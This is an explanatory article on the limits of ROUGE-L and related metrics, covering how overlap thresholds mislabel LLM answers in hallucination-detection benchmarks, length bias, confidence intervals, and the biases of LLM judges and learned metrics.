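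Fahimi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent data on which summaries people prefer, so nobody can say whether ROUGE-L or the judge picked the better model in any of the four settings.

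## ROUGE-L as a test of whether an answer is correct

Factual questions test metrics better than summaries do, because an answer is usually either right or wrong. Researchers also use ROUGE-L to grade language models' answers to such questions, and then use the grades to test *hallucination detectors*, which are methods for spotting false statements by a model.

A typical study has a model answer questions from a collection with short reference answers, such as TriviaQA. A program labels an answer correct if its ROUGE-L F1 reaches a threshold, and wrong otherwise. The detector gives each answer an uncertainty score without seeing the reference, and the researchers check whether the answers labeled wrong got higher scores.

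*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) describes one 2024 study that used a threshold of 0.3 and three that used 0.5. The practice was common but not universal. Five of the 14 evaluations of uncertainty methods listed in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) used ROUGE.

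### Correct answers that fail

If the reference has three words and a model's 20-word reply contains all of them in order, *L* is 3 and F1 is 6/23, or 0.26. The reply therefore fails even at the lower threshold.

A reply that contains the whole reference scores 2*m*/(*m* + *n*), the upper limit derived earlier. It reaches a threshold *t* only if *n* is at most *m* × (2/*t* − 1). The reply can therefore be at most three times as long as the reference at a threshold of 0.5, and about 5.7 times as long at 0.3.

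| Words in the reference | Longest reply that can pass at 0.5 | Longest reply that can pass at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 5 | 15 | 28 |

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Progress* that ROUGE's most frequent error is rejecting correct but wordy answers. In one example, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". A model replied with a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813 as the year of publication, which has an F1 of only 2/13, or 0.15. In another example, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model's wrong answer, "23 episodes", scores 0.50.

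Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers by three small models, then searched for the ROUGE-L threshold that best reproduced those labels for each model. The best thresholds were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.03. At 0.03, a 65-word reply can pass by containing a one-word reference answer.

Even with these thresholds, agreement was modest. Valjakka and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. ROUGE-L reached 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.81 between two people. A threshold low enough to accept long correct answers also accepts many long wrong ones. Of ROUGE-L's 245 errors, 197 were answers with false statements that it passed.

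### AUROC and two kinds of labeling error

Most of these studies rate detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two correct answers score 0.1 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.3 and 0.8, the correct answer scores lower in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

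The calculation needs to know which answers are correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens when some of those labels are wrong. Let *a* be the share of answers labeled correct that really are correct, and *b* the share labeled wrong that really are wrong. If the labeling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their formula simplifies to:

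measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1)

The last factor is the same for every detector, so errors of this kind pull all the results toward 0.5 without changing their expected order, provided *a* + *b* is more than 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 has a measured AUROC of 0.66. For labels that flip with probability *p*, Ielanskyi and colleagues give the formula true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*, which is equivalent when *a* and *b* both equal 1 − *p*.

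Errors that share a cause with the detector's scores are much more harmful, because they can change the ranking. Length is such a cause. Take 100 answers, half of them short and half long, where length says nothing about correctness:

| Answers | Truth | ROUGE-L label |
|---|---|---|
| 25 short | Correct | Correct |
| 25 short | Wrong | Wrong |
| 25 long | Correct | Wrong |
| 25 long | Wrong | Wrong |

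A detector that only measures length has a true AUROC of 0.50 here, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. Against the ROUGE-L labels it scores 0.83, because every answer labeled correct is short and two-thirds of those labeled wrong are long. A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80 scores lower against the same labels, at 0.70, because a third of the answers labeled wrong are actually correct.

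### Length in real detectors

The scores of many real detectors depend on answer length. *Negative sequence probability*, for example, multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each word. Each is below 1, so a longer answer looks less certain even if the model gave every word the same probability. *Perplexity* avoids this particular effect by averaging over the words.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on four question datasets and four models, changing only the measure of correctness used to label the answers. The seven measures included ROUGE-L, embedding similarity and an LLM judge. The ranking of the methods depended on the measure. Counting the words or letters in an answer was competitive when the labels were based on word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when language models labeled the answers by comparing them with the reference.

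To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers. The LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree, matched the human judgments best. Results for ROUGE-L F1 depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between collections.

Two features of the experiment affect how widely this result applies. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", so most replies would be longer than a reference of a few words. F1 would have performed better if the prompt had produced bare names and dates. The annotators also judged only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and were told not to use their own knowledge, so an error in the reference would count against a correct answer.

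The argument also applies to causes other than length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could both raise a detector's uncertainty and lower an answer's overlap with the reference.

Length can also be a real sign of hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on one collection, the share of one model's responses with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Part of the score of a detector that uses length may therefore come from detecting real hallucinations, but ROUGE-L labels can't show how much, because the labels themselves penalize length.

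### Is recall independent of length?

ROUGE-L recall seems to solve this problem because it doesn't penalize extra words. Santilli and colleagues call it "inherently independent of the generated answer's length". They used it with a threshold of 1, so an answer passes only if it contains every word of the reference in order. The 20-word reply that F1 rejects would pass this test.

The recall formula, *L*/*m*, doesn't contain *n*, but extra words can still raise *L*. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Lyon" has a recall of 0, while "Lyon, or possibly Paris" has a recall of 1. Recall therefore has a length bias opposite to F1's, since a longer answer is more likely to pass. This would make a detector that treats long answers as uncertain look worse than it is.

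How much this matters depends on how often extra words happen to include the reference answer. That should be rare for "1813" and more common for a name made of everyday words, such as "The Who". Santilli and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit recall by giving several answers at once. In their human evaluation, recall agreed with human judgments less well than the two language-model methods did, but better than the other measures.

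### Human labels for 200 answers

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L, at a threshold of 0.3, with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. Three people labeled 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real Google searches. The table gives the figures as printed. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people considered hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the method flagged.

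| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |

In the table, ROUGE has lower precision than the judge and identical recall. The discussion beside the table contradicts this: it describes ROUGE's precision as high and the judge's recall as much higher than ROUGE's. The abstract, which refers to ROUGE's "extremely low precision", is consistent with the table.

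The table is probably right, because all eight figures fit one set of whole-number counts, with agreement measured by Cohen's kappa. In these counts, 70 of the 200 answers are hallucinations, and the judge and ROUGE each catch 67 of them. The judge also wrongly flags 24 of the 130 correct answers, while ROUGE wrongly flags 100, which is the kind of error the length arithmetic predicts.

These rates don't describe ordinary answers. Janiak and colleagues explain in an appendix that they deliberately chose cases where ROUGE and the judge conflicted, to study how ROUGE fails. Judging from the counts, the two agreed on at least 70 of the 200, so the sample includes more than conflicts, but it still isn't random. ROUGE would probably agree with people more often on a random sample.

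Their results were more favorable to ROUGE when they used no threshold. With the judge's labels taken as the truth, ROUGE scored a correct answer above a wrong one 88% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Mistral, compared with 77% and 73% for BERTScore and 62% and 68% for BLEU. Much of the problem therefore comes from using a fixed threshold to turn the score into a yes or no.

### Detectors scored again

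Janiak and colleagues then scored existing detectors with both kinds of label. The table shows each detector's AUROC on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, with no example answers in the prompt. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. Eigenscore and eRank are calculated from the model's internal activations.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | LLM judge's labels |
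|---|---|---|
| Answer length | **0.934** | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | **0.729** |

Answer length ranks first with ROUGE-L labels and fourth with the judge's, while semantic entropy goes from last to first.

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference, 0.268, divided by the lower figure. A drop is usually expressed relative to the starting figure, which gives 31%. Neither percentage is a very good measure of the change, since a useless detector scores 0.5 and not 0. Perplexity's lead over guessing shrinks from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

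No detector except answer length lost more AUROC than this in any of the paper's tests, so the example isn't typical. ROUGE-L labelled only 7.8% of these Mistral answers correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% correct, so ROUGE-L must have rejected at least four in five of the answers that the judge accepted. For Llama's answers to TriviaQA questions, perplexity and semantic entropy both scored higher with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's, so the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too strong.

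The gap nearly closed for Llama when the prompt included five short example answers. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L then labeled 28.1% of its answers correct and the judge 29.2%. Perplexity's average AUROC over the three collections was 0.783 with one set of labels and 0.784 with the other. Mistral's answers improved less, and its perplexity AUROC still fell from 0.777 to 0.635 between the two sets. A fixed threshold distorts the results much less when a model's answers resemble the references.

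Length remained a fairly good detector even with the judge's labels. For Llama with example answers, the variation in length across ten answers to the same question had an average AUROC of 0.751, slightly above Eigenscore's 0.747 but below perplexity's 0.784. For Mistral, average length scored 0.713, above Eigenscore's 0.694 but below semantic entropy's 0.732. A new detector should at least outperform a word count, but these results don't make the more complex methods useless.

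In a further test, Janiak and colleagues duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. On NQ-Open, the detector's measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and 0.964 after four. They don't name the detector, though its starting AUROC matches perplexity's. Since padding the answers makes the detector look better, the evaluation must be measuring something other than the detection of false statements.

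### A defense of ROUGE-L labels

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) still defends ROUGE-L as a reliable labeler when a collection has many correct answers and they are fairly short. It compares the metric to grading a short-answer exam by keywords, and argues that small additions to an answer distort embedding similarity more than ROUGE-L. It recommends other methods for long answers and conversations.

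The defense holds if the model's answers are as short as the references, as the Llama results with example answers suggest. But recall measures whether the keywords appear, while F1 also penalizes the extra words around them.

### Labels in 2026 benchmarks

Newer work mostly relies on LLM judges. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using GPT-4o-mini labels and AUROC as the main measure. *CHORD* (2026) also uses a judge, and cites the recent criticism of ROUGE-L as the reason. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses a judge for three datasets but still uses a word-overlap F1 threshold of 0.5 for SQuAD, following that dataset's official scoring.

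Using a judge introduces new choices that can affect a detector's score, such as how to treat refusals. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, Li and colleagues leave them out, and *CHORD* groups them with correct answers. Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when its prompt included examples, so this choice alone can change the label of almost a fifth of the answers.

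The judge's instructions matter even more. Valjakka and colleagues gave judges either a strict prompt, under which any claim missing from the reference counts as a hallucination, or one that allows additional true details. With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa with human labels was between 0.02 and 0.31, depending on which model had written the answers. ROUGE-L did better, at 0.35 to 0.47 with thresholds chosen on separate answers. With the other prompt, GPT-5.4 reached 0.62 to 0.78. Much like thresholded F1, a strict judge tends to penalize longer answers, because they have more room for true details that a three-word reference leaves out.

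Long answers remain harder to label even with the better prompt. The three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Errors in the judges' labels could therefore account for some of the success of length as a detector. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) calls for human-verified labels in test data and points out that errors in automatic labels are systematic, not random.

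*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) instead matches hallucinated and correct answers so that both groups have similar lengths. Length alone then has an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.53, so a detector can't do well just by measuring it. But matching also removes any real information that length carries, so the results don't show how well a detector would do on answers of naturally varying length.

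Ielanskyi and colleagues show that researchers can make an uncertainty method look better by choosing how answers are labeled. They ranked 14 methods using labels from several LLM judges, then picked the labeling method that made each one look best. A method based on the least probable word in the answer ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases with the judges' labels and in 50% with the most favorable labeling. For a method that uses the length of the answer, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

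They recommend calculating AUROC separately for several judges and prompts and averaging the results. This reduces random variation but doesn't remove an error that all the judges share. They also recommend adding tasks that a program can check exactly, such as writing code that has to pass tests. A detector's score on those tasks doesn't depend on a reference text or an overlap threshold, but a detector that does well on code may not do well on questions about history or medicine.

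## How to interpret a disagreement between metrics

When two metrics rank two summarizers in opposite orders, there are four likely explanations. The scores may come from different software or settings, the test set may be too small, the summaries may differ in length, or the metrics may measure different qualities. Each explanation has its own check:

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it | What one can then claim |
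|---|---|---|---|
| Software or settings | Score all the summaries with one tool | The metrics now agree | The conflict came from the scoring, not from the summaries |
| Sampling noise | Calculate an interval for the score difference on each metric | At least one interval includes zero | The test doesn't show which system scores higher on that metric |
| Length | Compare precision, recall and length ratio, then score summaries of equal length | The conflict disappears at equal length | The ranking depends on length, and one system scores higher at the length tested |
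| Different qualities | Read the summaries on which the metrics split | The same kind of difference keeps appearing | Each system does better at something specific, such as coverage or brevity |

It makes sense to work down the table in order, because the first two checks take little effort and the other two depend on them. A precise interval around a miscalculated score is useless, and there is no point looking for the cause of a difference that may be due to chance. More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, the mistaken β of 1.2 gives extra credit for length, so a settings error can look like a length effect.

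### Scoring everything with one tool

In *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing passages that cite scientific papers, switching ROUGE packages raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about three points, mainly because only one of the packages stems words by default.

Papers seldom report enough settings for a reader to notice this, which matters because many rely on ROUGE alone. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) found that 69% of the papers that introduced a new summarization model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 did so. BLEU settings also go unreported. Post examined seven well-cited translation papers and couldn't tell for certain how four of them had calculated BLEU.

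Re-scoring requires the summaries themselves, not just their average scores. If nobody has published them, the conflict can't be resolved, and readers can say only that each paper reported a certain number. If the conflict remains after re-scoring, it comes from the metrics and not from differences between scoring programs.

### An interval for the difference

A test set is a sample of the texts a system might summarize, and another sample could give a different winner. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, described a way to estimate this uncertainty, called the *paired bootstrap*:

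1. Draw articles at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original. The same article can come up more than once, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate both systems' scores on the drawn articles and note the difference.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, then discard the 25 lowest and 25 highest differences. The remaining range is a 95% interval.

Suppose summarizer A beats B by 6, 4 and 1 ROUGE-L points on three articles and loses by 3 on a fourth, for an average lead of 2. If we draw four articles from this set with replacement and get the fourth article twice and the first two once each, the average lead is (6 + 4 − 3 − 3)/4, or 1. There are only 256 possible draws, and the middle 95% of them give leads from −1.25 to 5. This interval includes zero, so these articles don't show which summarizer scores higher.

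The interval narrows with the square root of the number of articles. If A leads by 0.5 points on average and the per-article differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3 with 400 articles. With the 11,490 articles of the CNN and Daily Mail test set, it runs from about 0.35 to 0.65.

Two metrics clearly disagree only if both their intervals exclude zero and lie on opposite sides of it. If only one interval excludes zero, the correct report is a win on that metric and no clear difference on the other. For BLEU, the program has to recalculate the pooled score for every draw.

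An interval that includes zero doesn't show that two systems are equally good. Koehn compared two translation systems whose BLEU scores differed by 2.0 points on 30,000 sentences. On 100 test sets of 300 sentences each, the better system scored higher on 99, but its lead was statistically significant on only 65.

A statistically significant difference isn't necessarily important, because a large enough test set makes almost any difference significant. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, recommends reporting the confidence interval for the difference. In one example, two programs that classify opinions in laptop reviews differed in accuracy by almost 0.05, with an interval from 0.013 to 0.08. A difference of 0.013 would hardly matter to a user, but 0.08 would be a substantial improvement.

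*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* gives a formula for choosing the size of a test set. The formula gives 246 examples for estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points. It is meant for yes-or-no results, and ROUGE-L scores vary less, so they should need fewer examples for the same margin. But the required number grows with the square of the precision, so a margin of half a point takes 100 times as many examples as a margin of five points.

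The bootstrap also can't correct for a test set that covers too narrow a range of texts. When Koehn used blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, one system's BLEU ranged from 21 to 37, compared with 27 to 31 for sentences spread across the whole collection. The usual version keeps the same references in every draw, although *References Matter* found that changing them can change how the systems rank. If a collection has several references per article, it is worth repeating the comparison with different ones.

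Human ratings also need confidence intervals. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* applied the paired bootstrap to human scores on 100 articles for every pair of summarizers, and checked whether each metric found the same significant differences. This is a fairer test of a metric than requiring it to reproduce differences that the human ratings don't establish.

### Comparing at equal length

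The next step is to look at precision, recall and the length ratio for each system. Sometimes these figures rule out length as an explanation. If the longer of two summaries has the higher ROUGE-L precision, it must also have the higher recall against the same reference, because it has more matches in total. It therefore has the higher F-score for any β, and its lead doesn't depend on how the metric weighs length.

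The result is ambiguous when the longer summary has higher recall and lower precision. The researcher then needs summaries of equal length, which usually means generating new ones. It takes less work to compare only the articles for which the two systems happened to produce summaries of similar length, but those articles may not be typical.

Koehn's paper tests how output length affects two metrics. He varied a setting that makes a translation system write more or less, and scored the results with BLEU and with GTM, a metric based on precision and recall that has no brevity penalty. When the output became too short, BLEU dropped sharply but GTM didn't. If these two metrics disagree about a system with short output, the brevity penalty alone could therefore be the cause.

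If the systems' ranking changes when their summaries are the same length, both results are true and belong in the report, for example as "B scores higher when each system sets its own length, and A scores higher at 60 words." If the metrics still disagree at several lengths, length is not the main cause, and the cause is probably something else in the text.

### Reading the summaries

To find out why the metrics disagree, a researcher can calculate the score difference between the two systems on each article under each metric, and pick out the articles where the metrics disagree. Reading a random sample of these is better than reading the most striking ones. It also helps to hide which system wrote each summary and to record the reason for each preference, such as a missing fact, a false statement, a paraphrase or a different order.

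The results describe only the articles on which the metrics disagree, so they can't show how often either metric is right overall. Measuring that requires a random sample of all the articles, including those on which the metrics agree.

*A Practical Guide* contains an example that shows why agreement needs checking too. The reference describes the purpose and results of the Apollo 11 mission. One answer copies much of its wording but says that the astronauts landed on Mars and collected Martian samples. Another gives the correct facts in different words. These are their scores if capital letters and punctuation are ignored:

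| Answer | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU | WER (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, similar wording | **0.66** | **0.37** | **0.48** |
| Correct, different wording | 0.32 | 0.09 | At least 0.70 |

All three metrics rank the false answer first by a wide margin, and anyone who reads the two answers can see that the ranking is wrong.

### Reliability and validity

The Apollo example illustrates the difference between reliability and validity. A metric is *reliable* if it gives consistent results when nothing relevant has changed. It is *valid* for a purpose if its scores can support the conclusions people draw from them. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting questions for people who use LLM judges, takes its definition of validity from the social sciences, which requires that scores can be interpreted meaningfully in relation to a specific, defined concept.

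ROUGE-L is reliable in the sense that the same program with the same settings always gives the same score for the same texts. It is a valid measure of how much of a reference's wording a summary repeats in order, but not of factual accuracy. If one metric measures wording and another measures something else, they can therefore disagree without either being faulty.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a two-part test for evaluators. An evaluator's verdict should change when an edit changes the relevant quality and stay the same when it doesn't. ROUGE-L can fail both parts, since it penalizes synonyms and can miss a reversed meaning.

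Chen and colleagues applied the test to seven LLM judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. With the judges set to comparable levels of consistency, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. On consistency alone, these judges would have scored very highly. But detecting overstated claims is a narrow task, and the same judges may be more sensitive to other faults in a summary.

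### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose two metrics each rank 80% of system pairs correctly, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)). If the second metric always gives the same ranking as the first, their agreement adds no information, and they are right 80% of the time. Real metrics fall between these two cases, and ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLEU are probably close to the second because they compare the same words with the same reference.

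In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) used about 270,000 scores from summarization, translation, dialogue and image description to measure how similarly metrics rank systems. On average, two automatic metrics ordered 20% of system pairs differently, while an automatic metric and a human rating ordered 35% differently. Newer metrics based on language models also gave rankings much like those of ROUGE and BLEU.

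Colombo and colleagues also trained a model to predict human ratings from all the automatic metrics at once. The correlation between its predictions and the ratings rarely exceeded 0.4. Human ratings of one quality, such as readability, predicted ratings of another much better. The researchers suggest this is because good systems tend to be good at everything, but another possible reason is that a rater's general impression of a text influences every rating.

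Language models used as judges also share errors. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared several of them with human raters.

Two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether source articles supported their summaries. They gave the same verdict 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. But a smaller model trained for this task correlated better with the human judgments than any of the LLM judges did (0.59, against 0.50 for the best one). The two judges' higher agreement therefore did not show that they were more accurate.

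Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that a judge model's errors on repeated votes correlated at 0.66 to 0.97, so a majority vote was hardly more accurate than a single vote.

### Human and task-based tests

Researchers disagree about what to do with overlap metrics. In *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, the language-generation researcher Reiter says he wants far more high-quality human evaluation and new automatic methods. He describes a student whose summaries had good ROUGE scores but were unusable for their intended purpose because they were full of invented content.

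Reiter's main evidence comes from a study of summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, in which researchers measured how long doctors took to correct the summaries. The number of single-character edits needed to turn a summary into a human-written note predicted correction time better than any of seven versions of ROUGE. Its correlation with correction time was only 0.55, and Reiter thinks a useful metric should reach at least 0.7.

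The result is convincing for that task, but it doesn't show that edit distance is a better metric in general. Correcting a text consists of making edits, so a count of edits has a natural advantage there. The broader argument for task-based tests is stronger, because saving a doctor's time is valuable in itself, unlike matching words. But it would be too expensive to have doctors correct the output of every experimental version of a system. Ordinary human ratings are cheaper but can also favor longer summaries.

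### More references or more metrics

*A Practical Guide*, by three Google researchers, recommends keeping overlap metrics but scoring each answer against several varied, well-written references. This makes rankings steadier and gives a correct paraphrase more chances to match. The metric still can't detect false statements, and length still affects the score.

The guide also recommends tracking several metrics, because no single one covers everything. This is useful if the metrics measure different things and the researcher reports them separately. Averaging them is riskier, because the metric with the widest spread of scores can determine the result. ROUGE-L ranked the three council summaries B, A, C, and BLEU ranked them C, A, B. The averages of the two scores are 0.63 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.74 for C, which gives the same order as BLEU because the BLEU scores span 0.40 and the ROUGE-L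 scores only 0.10.

A better approach is to use human ratings to learn how to combine the metrics. Gehrmann notes that MetaMetrics, which does this, scored highly both in a translation competition and on a benchmark for models that rate chatbot answers, though it needed a different combination for each. The low correlations reported by Colombo and colleagues suggest that combining metrics helps little if they all miss the same things.

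### LLM judges

An LLM judge avoids the most obvious failures of word overlap because it can recognize a paraphrase and notice a false claim, such as that Apollo 11 went to Mars. But it has its own biases. Yang and colleagues found that reversing the order in which judges saw two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 14.7% of those of the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Padding an answer with empty text also affected the stronger judges, though less than the weaker ones.

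Evidence on length is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments that found almost no bias toward wordy answers. They also found that programs using only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets for judges. A high score on these test sets therefore does not prove good judgment, since a judge might match the labels partly because of the length of the answers.

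Metrics built on a language model may also favor summaries written by that model. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) found this bias in metrics based on models such as BART and T5, most strongly when the metric used no reference summary. Some of the metrics also gave higher scores to longer summaries. These models are now old, but the finding is a good reason not to use a model to compare its own summaries with those of other models.

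*Blind to the Human Touch* examined how judges' choices between two summaries vary with the word overlap between them. The judges, nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, compared human summaries with model-written ones of about the same length. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted as a preference only if it was the same both times. The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but one preferred the model-written summary more strongly when it overlapped less with the human one, as measured by an average of ROUGE and BLEU scores. When the overlap was high, presentation order influenced their choices more.

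A summary that has little overlap with the human one gets a low ROUGE-L score but tends to do well with these judges, so some conflicts between the two methods are predictable. Such a conflict isn't evidence that either method is right. The judges weren't necessarily wrong, since the study didn't ask people which summaries were better, and the model-written ones may often have been. Many of the high-overlap summaries were also rewordings of the human summary, which left the judge with little to choose between. Larger and newer judges may behave differently.

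*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers need to test a judge's validity and reliability in the context where they intend to use it. For summaries, that means comparing its judgments with human judgments on the same kind of text and over the same range of lengths.

### Length bias in learned translation metrics

Trained metrics can also have length biases, and these can be harder to predict than ROUGE-L's because no simple formula describes them. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested six metrics that rate a translation without a reference. Two were models trained on human ratings, and four used language models to list a translation's errors. The researchers started with a short, error-free translation and added more error-free text from the same document, up to five segments of one or two sentences each.

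All six metrics gave longer passages lower scores in all ten languages tested. On a 100-point scale, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for the trained metric MetricX-24 and 1.8 to 8.6 points for a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. MetricX-24 scored longer passages lower mostly because its training data contained too few long translations without errors. Training it to predict errors per unit of length reduced the problem, but using a larger model did not.

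Longer wording of the same content had a different effect. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations that two professional translators had rated as equally good, one shorter than the other. For translations out of English, MetricX-24 favored the shorter version in 56.4% of cases, while a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 40.6%. Two smaller LLM judges showed almost no preference. Learned metrics thus penalized additional content, but their response to wordiness varied.

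Giving MetricX-24 a reference weakened the bias without removing it. Replacing ROUGE-L with a learned metric therefore doesn't make the length check unnecessary.

### When overlap scores are still useful

Overlap scores take very little computation and work best for tracking one system over time, with the same test articles, references, scoring software and output length, because most of the biases then affect every version about equally. If ROUGE-L suddenly drops by five points after an update to the system, something has probably gone wrong, but a small rise is much weaker evidence of improvement.

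*A Practical Guide* also recommends ROUGE when an answer must contain particular terms, or when the system should match the specific length and style of the references. In both cases, wording is part of what the user wants.

These uses become less safe once developers optimize for the score. Gehrmann reports that researchers who trained models directly on overlap metrics got text that scored well but wasn't fluent. A system tuned to raise ROUGE-L may get better at matching references without producing better summaries.

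### What to report

A reader can carry out most of the checks if a paper includes the following:

- the software and its version, the type of ROUGE-L, the value of β, and the settings for stemming and sentence splitting
- the number of references and how the program combined their scores
- precision, recall and F1, with each system's average length and length ratio
- the number of articles, and the score difference with its interval
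- the summaries themselves, so that others can score them again
- the number of summaries that people read, how the researchers chose them, and what the readers found

If the study uses an LLM judge, Yang and colleagues recommend also reporting how often its verdict changes when the answers switch places, how it responds to padding, how many of its replies the software couldn't interpret, and how strongly errors correlate across votes. The judge's exact model and prompt belong in the report too, because changing either can change the result.

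A well-supported result might then read: "On 2,000 news articles, A scored 1.1 points higher than B on whole-text ROUGE-L F1 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.6), but its summaries were 40% longer. At 60 words each, the difference was 0.1 points (−0.4 to 0.6)." A reader can see from this that A's lead depends on its longer summaries, but not whether those summaries are more accurate or more useful.
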